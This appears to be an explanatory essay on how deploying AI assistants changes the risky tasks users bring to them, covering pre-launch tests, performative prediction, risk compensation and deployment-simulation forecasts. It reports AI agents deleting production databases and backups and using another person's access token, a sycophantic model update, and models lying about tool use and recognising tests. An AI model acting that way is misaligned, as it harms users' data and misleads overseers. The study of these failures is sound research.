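# How deploying an AI assistant changes which risky tasks users bring to it

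## What tests before launch measure and what changes afterwards

Companies that develop AI assistants test each new model before release to judge how much harm it is likely to do. The developer chooses the tasks in those tests, but after release users may bring harder or more dangerous tasks than the developer tried, or check the results less closely. If they do, the developer can misjudge the harm that follows. This problem affects both chat assistants, which answer in text, and agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages.

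In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, powered by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April the agent deleted the live production database that the company's customers depended on, along with the backups. It did this with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misreading a routine task.

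Anthropic tested this model extensively and published the results in February in a system card, the report a developer issues on a model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a score of about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and about 65% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that each run in an isolated container. Anthropic also wrote more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which gave the model a chance to wipe data volumes or overwrite a colleague's work. Opus 4.6 was more cautious in these scenarios than its predecessor. Staff who used the model in their daily work saw it act less carefully. It once used another person's access token that it had found on an internal system. Another time, it shut down every process the user was running to stop one that appeared broken.

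Anthropic had tested for destructive actions and found some, but its tests could not measure how many customers would give an agent the power to delete a live database, or how closely they would watch it. One founder's account of one failure does not establish a trend, and the cloud provider, Railway, contributed to the failure by letting the same call erase the backups, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* points out. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit also reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything (Fortune, 2025).

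### Which tasks developers test

An assistant's task mix is the share of user requests that each kind of task makes up. Using a test result to predict harm requires assuming a task mix, and the assumed mix depends on the kind of test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the usual kinds: standard evaluation sets, hands-on sessions with experts, safety evaluations that include adversarial testing, and trials with a small number of users. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update to its model GPT-4o that had passed most of its checks.

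Fixed benchmarks test every model on the same list of tasks. SWE-bench Verified weights its 500 problems equally, so its score predicts success in use only if users' requests resemble a random sample of those problems. Usually they don't. Real tasks tend to be more complex and more varied, as *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes, and developers have time to test only some of them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) restates the assumption as a statistically testable hypothesis that the benchmark and the deployment have the same distribution of tasks. Its main example is a study by Bean and colleagues in which language models scored 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. Differences in the tasks account for only part of that gap, and the rest arose because the benchmark's scoring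 did not track what happened to real users.

Safety tests more often use prompts that testers pick because they are difficult or adversarial. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for instance, are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call such material "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. These prompts help testers find faults, but the failure rate on them is not the rate that ordinary users will meet. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) adds that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers provoke the harm, how they score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. A test that produces no harmful replies may also be weak evidence. With 520 prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench, such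 a result barely separates a model that fails once in a thousand prompts from one that fails once in two thousand. Kaur calculates that it multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by 0.77, where 1 would be no evidence.

In expert probing, specialists try to get the model to do something dangerous, or the developer measures how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. This doesn't require a task mix, because the aim is usually a ceiling test, which looks for the most dangerous thing a model can do when pushed, regardless of how often users ask for it. For many dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score that any training snapshot of Opus 4.6 reached, including snapshots without safety training. This is a sensible way to find an upper limit, but it doesn't measure how often anyone will approach that limit.

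Small trials with users come closest to real use. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a fraction of its users and compares their ratings. Anthropic let its staff use versions of Opus 4.6 for ordinary engineering and checked about a tenth of the model's actions with an automated monitor. The mix of tasks in such a trial is real, but it reflects only the people taking part, who may be the developer's own engineers, and the few weeks the trial lasts. A harm that results from one task in a hundred thousand will probably not appear.

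Williams and colleagues propose a newer method, deployment simulation, which forecasts an unreleased model's behaviour after launch by testing it on past users' conversations. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, let the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Past users, rather than testers, therefore choose the tasks. Williams and colleagues state that the forecast holds only for the traffic they sampled.

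### The harm formula

A simple formula keeps the different ways of going wrong apart. Over some period, such as a month,

expected harm = N × Σₖ p(k) × h(k)

where N is the number of tasks that users give the assistant, p(k) is the share of those tasks that are of kind k, and h(k) is the harm rate of kind k. The harm rate is the chance that one task of that kind ends in serious harm, under the supervision it actually gets. The shares p(k) add up to one, and together they are the task mix. The sum is therefore the average chance of serious harm per task, and multiplying it by N gives the expected number of seriously harmful tasks. Every serious harm counts equally in this version, which is crude, and anyone who wants to treat a leaked password differently from a poisoned water supply has to add a weight for severity.

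A pre-launch estimate is a developer's judgement, made before release, of how often or how badly a model will cause harm. Few developers write down all the terms, but any estimate of the total implies some value for each. Task shift is the difference between the task mix that the developer assumed or tested before launch and the mix after launch. If the developer later learns the true share of each kind of task, it can correct the estimate by reweighting, which means recomputing a test result so that each kind counts in proportion to its share of real use. The shares would come from usage telemetry, which consists of records of real use, such as conversations, tool calls, permissions and session lengths, that developers usually analyse in aggregate. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of task that nobody tested, because there is no h(k) to reweight.

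Engineers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, roads and traffic in which they have evaluated the vehicle, and they make no claim beyond it without more evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a safety claim about any AI system should likewise include who will use it and under which conditions. The comparison only partly fits, because a carmaker can stop a vehicle from driving itself outside its domain, whereas a general-purpose assistant is sold precisely because it accepts almost any task.

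### Four changes after launch

After launch, new kinds of people start using the assistant. The number of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, outside software, the fastest-growing occupations among Claude Code users up to April were management, sales and law. If a payroll department starts using an agent that only programmers used before, the share of tasks that involve salaries goes up. This is a composition effect, a change in the task mix that comes from who is using the assistant rather than from any individual changing behaviour. It can lower risk as well as raise it, because newcomers tend to give an agent less freedom.

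Existing users may also escalate, meaning that they bring harder or more hazardous tasks as they gain experience or as models improve. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, which may be a sign of escalation. Anthropic lists more ambitious tasks, growing trust and a better product as likely reasons, but cannot separate them. To tell escalation from a composition effect, an analyst has to follow the same users over time.

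Users also bring tasks that nobody would have attempted unaided. Anthropic describes a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses across a folder of contracts, and suggests that people who know their own field well may now do technical work that was previously beyond them. These tasks raise N, as do tasks that users once did by hand and now give to the assistant. All of the harm from a task is additional if nobody would have tried it without the assistant. But someone who used to edit a company database manually already made mistakes, so the additional harm is only the difference between the assistant's harm rate and their own.

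New users, escalation and newly possible tasks all change N and p, and they can also change h when the tasks within one kind get harder. For example, "change a database" covers both a test table with ten rows and the records of every customer. If users move from test tables to customer records, the share of database tasks stays the same but their harm rate rises. A finer list of kinds would count this as a change in p instead, but no list is fine enough to capture every such shift.

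Loosening supervision affects h directly. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so part of what looks like neglect is a different style of oversight.

Manual approval may not have been an effective safeguard to begin with. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers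 had none of their own data at stake, which probably made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change. However, its analysis of real sessions also favored the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and users may have picked the mode to suit the job. Even so, whether less human checking raises the harm rate depends on what replaces it.

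### Difficulty and hazard

A task is difficult if a skilled person would need a long time to do it, or if assistants often fail at it. It is hazardous if it could cause serious damage. A hazardous task can be easy, as when a single call deleted the PocketOS database. A long mathematical proof may be extremely difficult without endangering anyone.

Anthropic has used a 0-to-10 scale that measures only severity. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic also had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls for risk and, separately, for how independently the agent was acting. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 out of 10 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine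 monitoring of computer systems averaged 1.1 and 8.0.

Difficulty still affects harm, but in opposite ways for accidents and misuse. A harder task gives the assistant more chances to make a mistake that causes an accident, and the hazard determines how much harm the mistake does. Misuse causes harm when the assistant succeeds, so a task that is too difficult for it is safe, and a better model raises the harm rate.

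Much of the evidence about what people bring to assistants concerns difficulty or something close to it. The research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic estimated the value of Claude Code sessions from what a freelancer would charge for the work, and found that the average rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Both measures help show how ambitious the tasks are, but not necessarily how risky they are. A freelancer may well charge more for a website than for a short script that deletes old customer records, even though a mistake in the script could ruin the business.

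### Four views of how much it matters

One view is that people give a capable assistant more hazardous tasks and watch it less as they come to trust it, so pre-launch estimates of risk tend to be too low. Supporters of deployment simulation think the task mix changes slowly enough for recent conversations to predict how the next release will behave. A more reassuring view is that people do hazardous work themselves, so most of the tasks they add after launch are harmless. Others, who think worst cases matter more than typical use, argue that the task mix matters little because a few extreme events make up most of the expected harm, and that developers should look for those events with ceiling tests.

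## The view that capable assistants attract riskier work

People who expect pre-launch estimates to be too low argue that an assistant changes which tasks users bring to it. As a model improves, users trust it with matters they would once have kept to themselves or taken to another person. The developer may not have tests for these matters, because few users were raising them when it designed its tests. The best-documented example involves a chat assistant rather than an agent.

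### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chat assistant ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI found that, as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company watched early use for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended roughly five days after the rollout began.

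The update had done well in the standard evaluations, including those for behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. OpenAI's safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although they also included questions about suicide and health. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and launched it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, and a month before the launch its *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, had described ways to study it, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

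In its 2 May account, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people now used ChatGPT for advice on intimate matters, which had been less common a year earlier. The company had not made such advice a primary focus, and it promised to make it a larger part of its safety work.

Task shift was only part of the failure, because the model had changed too. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Restoring the old model largely solved the problem, although users presumably kept asking for the same kinds of advice. The trial before launch is also evidence against blaming the task mix alone. Its participants were real users with current problems, but it missed the fault because it recorded what they liked rather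 than what harmed them.

The shift in users' tasks explains better than the change in the model why OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and why the fault mattered so much. An overly agreeable reply does little damage when someone wants a birthday poem, but it could do a lot when someone asks whether to stop taking their medication. The effects of the two changes also multiply. If personal advice doubles its share of all tasks and an update triples the harm rate for such advice, the harm from it rises sixfold, while a developer that notices only the change in the model expects it to triple.

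### Whether personal use has grown

OpenAI gave no figure for the growth in personal advice. Its later data on consumer accounts also suggest growth but don't confirm it. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reviewed OpenAI's automated classification of a million requests a month, in which work-related requests fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes the decline as steady up to December 2025. However, much of what replaced work was harmless. Requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%, while practical guidance, which covers health and fitness but also tutoring and how-to questions, rose only from 26.1% to 28.1%.

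Some of the change reflects a shift in who uses ChatGPT. The share of requests from users aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%, and the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. The data also exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so some of the missing work may have moved there. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, but a broader range is not necessarily more hazardous.

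Published estimates of how often people ask ChatGPT for personal advice use definitions too different to show a trend. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that a 2025 OpenAI study put advice on relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, at 1.9% of conversations. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report on a leaked document that puts "life advice" at about 15%, nearly half of it about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Much of the gap could come from the difference in definitions rather than from a large increase within about a year.

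The clearest sign of growth is a November 2025 survey by the think tank RAND, which asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) had described an estimate of about one in eight as the first nationally representative one. The newer survey is also relevant to supervision, because 63% of those who had sought such advice had told nobody about it. But it counted people rather than tasks, and it covered everyday distress, which is usually far from a crisis. Its results also don't show how much of the increase came from teenagers who had just discovered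 chatbots and how much from existing users who had begun to confide in them.

### Conversations about suicide, psychosis and dependence

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble. The table combines the shares in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with the headcounts in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which assume 800 million weekly users. The last column gives OpenAI's estimate of how much, in real use, an update to its GPT-5 model reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards.

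| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week | Fall in inadequate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | about 80% |

The categories overlap, and the message share for suicide also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures don't show whether the level has grown, or that ChatGPT attracts people in distress, because any product with 800 million users will have many users in distress. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

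A trend would be hard to measure even with a second set of figures. Suppose that 0.05% of conversations involve a crisis, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 0.15% of all conversations, two thirds of them wrongly. If engineers then halved the false flags, the share flagged would fall to about 0.10% even if users behaved the same. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these figures.

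OpenAI's next update on the subject, *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), mentions more than 900 million weekly users but does not update the earlier percentages. If the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, the number of people would have risen from 1.2 million to about 1.35 million a week. That would increase N, the number of tasks, without changing the task mix. The increase matters for total harm, but it is not evidence that users escalate.

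OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before launch. Supporters of this view would note that OpenAI wrote these tests after people had begun bringing such problems to its assistant.

### Performative prediction

Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, studies models that change the data they are later used on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank charges higher interest to people it considers risky, the higher rate makes them more likely to default.

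Standard theory assumes that a model's cases come from a fixed distribution D, which specifies how often each possible case turns up. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use. D(θ) is the distribution that results once people have responded to that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that it brings about:

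PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a single case, ℓ is the loss (a number for how badly the model does on that case), and E means the average. The model appears twice in the formula because it affects both how well each case goes and which cases turn up. It can therefore improve on every case and still have a higher performative risk if it attracts enough difficult ones.

To apply this to an assistant, let Z be a task and the supervision the user gives it, and let ℓ be 1 if the task ends in serious harm and 0 otherwise. The performative risk is then the average harm per task, Σₖ p(k) × h(k), but the task mix p now also depends on the model.

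Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later review with the same main title, split this risk into two parts. If φ is the model in use today and θ is its successor, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on distribution D. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's harm on the tasks that people gave the old one. A developer can estimate it before launch by replaying past conversations. The expression in square brackets is the effect of task shift, which nobody can observe until people have the new model. People who think that capable assistants attract riskier work are claiming that the bracket is usually positive.

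Developers commonly respond to a shift by retraining on newer data. A model is performatively stable if retraining would not change it, because it is already the best model for the data that it brings about:

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle.

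A stable model need not be the best one. In a toy example from their paper, a model predicts whether a coin will land heads, and the prediction shifts the odds towards the predicted side. The chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where X is a visible feature equal to +1 or −1, and the model predicts ½ + θX. If μ is 0.2 and the prediction has no effect (ε = 0), the best θ is 0.2. If ε is 0.2, retraining from there moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The lowest performative risk is at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. Retraining never gets there, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how a more extreme prediction would change them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model generates never give a reason to change it.

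The differences between an assistant and a bank's lending model mostly strengthen the case for concern. The bank's applicants all want a loan, but an assistant's users choose what to ask for. The tasks they bring to a new model, D(θ), can therefore include some that never occurred under the old one, D(φ), and reweighting old data can't account for those. Developers also train assistants largely to be useful. A model could be stable by that standard while attracting more and more hazardous work, and retraining would not reveal the problem. Something similar could have happened with GPT-4o if OpenAI had kept training on ratings from users who enjoyed being agreed with.

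In the basic theory, the same model always produces the same distribution, however long people have used it. But users learn what an assistant can do and whether to trust it, so the tasks they bring may change even if the model does not. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) covers variants of the theory with memory. It also explains that finding the best model, rather than a merely stable one, usually requires exploring how the data respond to many different models. For an assistant, that would mean releasing many models to the public to see what people do with them, which would not be a safe way to measure danger.

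Performative prediction gives a reason to expect that deploying an assistant will change which tasks users bring to it, but doesn't determine whether those tasks will be more or less harmful on average. A forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers to it, which makes the forecast wrong. A new assistant could similarly draw in many users with trivial requests, which would lower the average harm per task. The claim that the shift is towards danger therefore needs a theory of how people respond to safety.

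### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means that people use a tool more dangerously because it has become safer. If users pay attention to how reliable an assistant is, each improvement gives them a reason to bring it riskier tasks.

Whether this cancels the improvement is a matter of arithmetic. Measure the hazard of a set of tasks by the harm that the old assistant would have caused on them. If a new assistant cuts the harm per unit of hazard by a fraction r, and users respond by taking on a fraction g more hazard, then

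new harm ÷ old harm = (1 − r) × (1 + g)

Suppose the new assistant halves the harm per unit of hazard, so that r is 0.5. If users take on 50% more hazard, harm falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its old level. If they take on 150% more, it rises to 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The break-even increase in hazard is g = r/(1 − r), which here is 100%. Larger improvements are much harder to cancel. If an assistant removes 90% of the harm per unit, users would have to take on ten times as much hazard as before to bring harm back to its old level.

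However, a pre-launch estimate can be too low even when harm falls. A developer that expected people to keep using the assistant as before would have forecast 0.5 in both cases. The true figure is 50% above the forecast when users take on 50% more hazard, and two and a half times the forecast when they take on 150% more. Estimates are therefore biased if users take on even somewhat more hazard, but better assistants make the world more dangerous only if users take on much more.

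OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations allow a rough estimate of how much extra use would offset better replies. If the share of inadequate replies in conversations about suicide fell by 65%, there would have to be almost 2.9 times as many of these conversations to produce as many inadequate replies as before. Growth of 46%, the increase RAND found among young people who seek advice about everyday distress, would leave the total at about half its old level. The calculation treats all inadequate replies as equally harmful, and these conversations could increase for reasons other than the better replies.

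The classic evidence on compensation comes from cars. In the 1960s the United States began requiring new cars to have safety features such as seat belts, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that changes in driving had cancelled virtually all of the benefit. His data over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

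Other researchers soon disputed this. In *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (1977), Leon Robertson objected to Peltzman's statistical model and treatment of motorcyclists, among other things. He later studied fatal crashes and found that the federal standards had saved many lives, with no matching rise in pedestrian deaths. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984), Crandall and Graham found signs of compensation, but the direct benefit of safer cars was much larger.

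Later studies mostly suggest that riskier behavior offsets only part of a safety measure's benefit, or none of it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that most did not support the idea that helmets encourage risk-taking.

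There are exceptions. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied American stock car racing, where drivers have an unusually strong reason to respond to added safety by driving faster. They found that head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while the number of accidents went up.

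In his review *Risky Business* (2000), James Hedlund argued that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure by taking more risk if they notice it, if it affects them, if they gain something by changing their behaviour, and if nobody tightly controls what they do. A driver barely notices a stronger door frame and gains only a few minutes by speeding. Someone who uses an assistant every day notices when it stops making mistakes, can save hours by delegating more, and often delegates without anyone checking. By these criteria, users should compensate more for a more reliable assistant than drivers do for seat belts.

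A simple model shows when users could take on enough extra risk to cancel an assistant's safety gains, or more than cancel them. Suppose a user chooses an amount of hazard x and gains x if nothing goes wrong. A disaster destroys that gain along with something the user already has, such as a working database, worth k. Let the chance of avoiding disaster be e^(−x/s), where s measures how safe the assistant is. The user's best choice is then x = s − k, or no hazard if s is smaller than k.

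If k is zero, a user with an assistant twice as safe takes twice the hazard, so the chance of disaster stays the same. If k is 1, the chance of disaster rises as the assistant gets safer, from zero at s = 1, where the user takes no hazard, to 39% at s = 2 and 53% at s = 4. But if the user runs out of worthwhile hazards, say at x = 3, further improvements lower the chance of disaster, to 26% at s = 10.

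Aviation may have followed a similar path. If aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, better engineering made it far safer, because pilots had little to gain from recklessness.

Much of the disagreement about assistants is over where they are on this path. Those who expect riskier use think assistants are still near the beginning, with much valuable and hazardous work that people have not yet handed over. The growing length of uninterrupted runs in Claude Code is consistent with that view, though run length is a better measure of difficulty than of hazard. The model also depends on the assumption that users know how safe the assistant is and bear the losses themselves. Users who overrate its safety will accept more hazard than they would if they knew better. And when an agent deletes a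 database that other companies depend on, as happened at PocketOS, some of the losses fall on people who had no say in how much hazard to accept.

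## The view that recent conversations predict the next release

If a better assistant leads users to bring it riskier work, the change may be gradual. In that case, what they asked the last model is still a good guide to what they will ask the next one. Deployment simulation depends on this assumption. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method by forecasting how often new models would misbehave and then checking the forecasts against real use.

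The forecast estimates the new model's loss on the tasks users brought to the old model, written Risk(θ, D(φ)) in the notation of performative prediction. It uses this in place of PR(θ), the new model's loss on the tasks users will bring to it, and so leaves out task shift. If task shift has a large effect, the forecast should be badly wrong.

### How the replay works

Suppose OpenAI wants to use recent conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. It picks user messages at random from those conversations and has GPT-5.4 reply to each, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.

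An automated audit searches these new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI adds any that matter to its list and writes a grading prompt for each kind. It then freezes the prompts so that a change in the grader isn't mistaken for a change in the model. A grader model applies the prompts to all the replies, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. After launch, OpenAI runs the same prompts on real GPT-5.4 conversations. It checks whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

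The replay covers only one reply, so it misses cases where GPT-5.4's answer would have led the user to ask for something else. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

Another advantage of the method is that models rarely recognise it as a test. When asked to tell evaluations from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of samples from each group of conventional tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, which would make a pre-launch estimate of bad behaviour too low even if the task mix stayed the same.

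### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others cover dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's output.

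The team fixed only its GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the results. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and then made the simulation more realistic. It registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before any member looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Across the three launches, 13 of the harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the most widely reported result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 (54%). However, three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and so could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 correctly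 and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 changes came from the GPT-5.4 launch. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted two.

Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is weak evidence of a good forecast here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

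A formal comparison gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues had hypothesised that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so the data did not support the hypothesis. The table shows some of the successes and failures, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
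|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, making the actual rate 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method. Their scoring rule gives most weight to large misses on common behaviours. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

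The simulation was more useful when rates changed. It came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. A developer can't use this difference directly, because it doesn't know before launch which rates will change. Still, the strength of the old rates as a forecast partly supports the broader view that recent conversations predict the next release. Nearly half of the rates hardly moved, even though both the model and its users had changed since GPT-5.2.

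Correcting mistakes also narrowed the simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts. After seeing the outcomes, the team found an error in its estimates from those prompts. Fixing it made the estimates more accurate, so the simulation beat them in six of nine categories instead of eight. Williams and colleagues therefore say this result should not count as confirmation, though it is still statistically significant. They also found a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts that had favoured the simulation.

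OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. That is probably accurate enough for many launch decisions. The larger misses are more worrying because all five GPT-5.4 forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low. This would be expected if capable assistants attract riskier work, so it is important to know whether the errors came from changes in what users did or from the simulation.

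### Separating the change in conversations from a faulty replay

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could replay its own conversations as well as the older ones from GPT-5.2. This allowed them to split each error into two factors:

forecast ÷ actual rate = conversation factor × replay factor

The conversation factor compares GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated rate on its own conversations. The model and the replay environment are the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the conversations. The replay factor compares GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations with its actual rate in use. Both rates use conversations from the same deployment, so a difference means the simulation was unrealistic.

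For example, suppose the forecast is 10 flagged replies per 100,000, a replay of the new conversations gives 15, and the actual rate is 30. The conversation factor is 10/15, or two thirds, and the replay factor is 15/30, or a half. Multiplied together, they make the forecast a third of the actual rate. If the actual rate had been 10, the replay factor would have been 1.5 and the two errors would have cancelled, so an accurate forecast does not prove that users' tasks stayed the same.

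Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since corrected. Their explanation fits the inaccurate prediction for calculator hacking, which depends on how the browser tool works.

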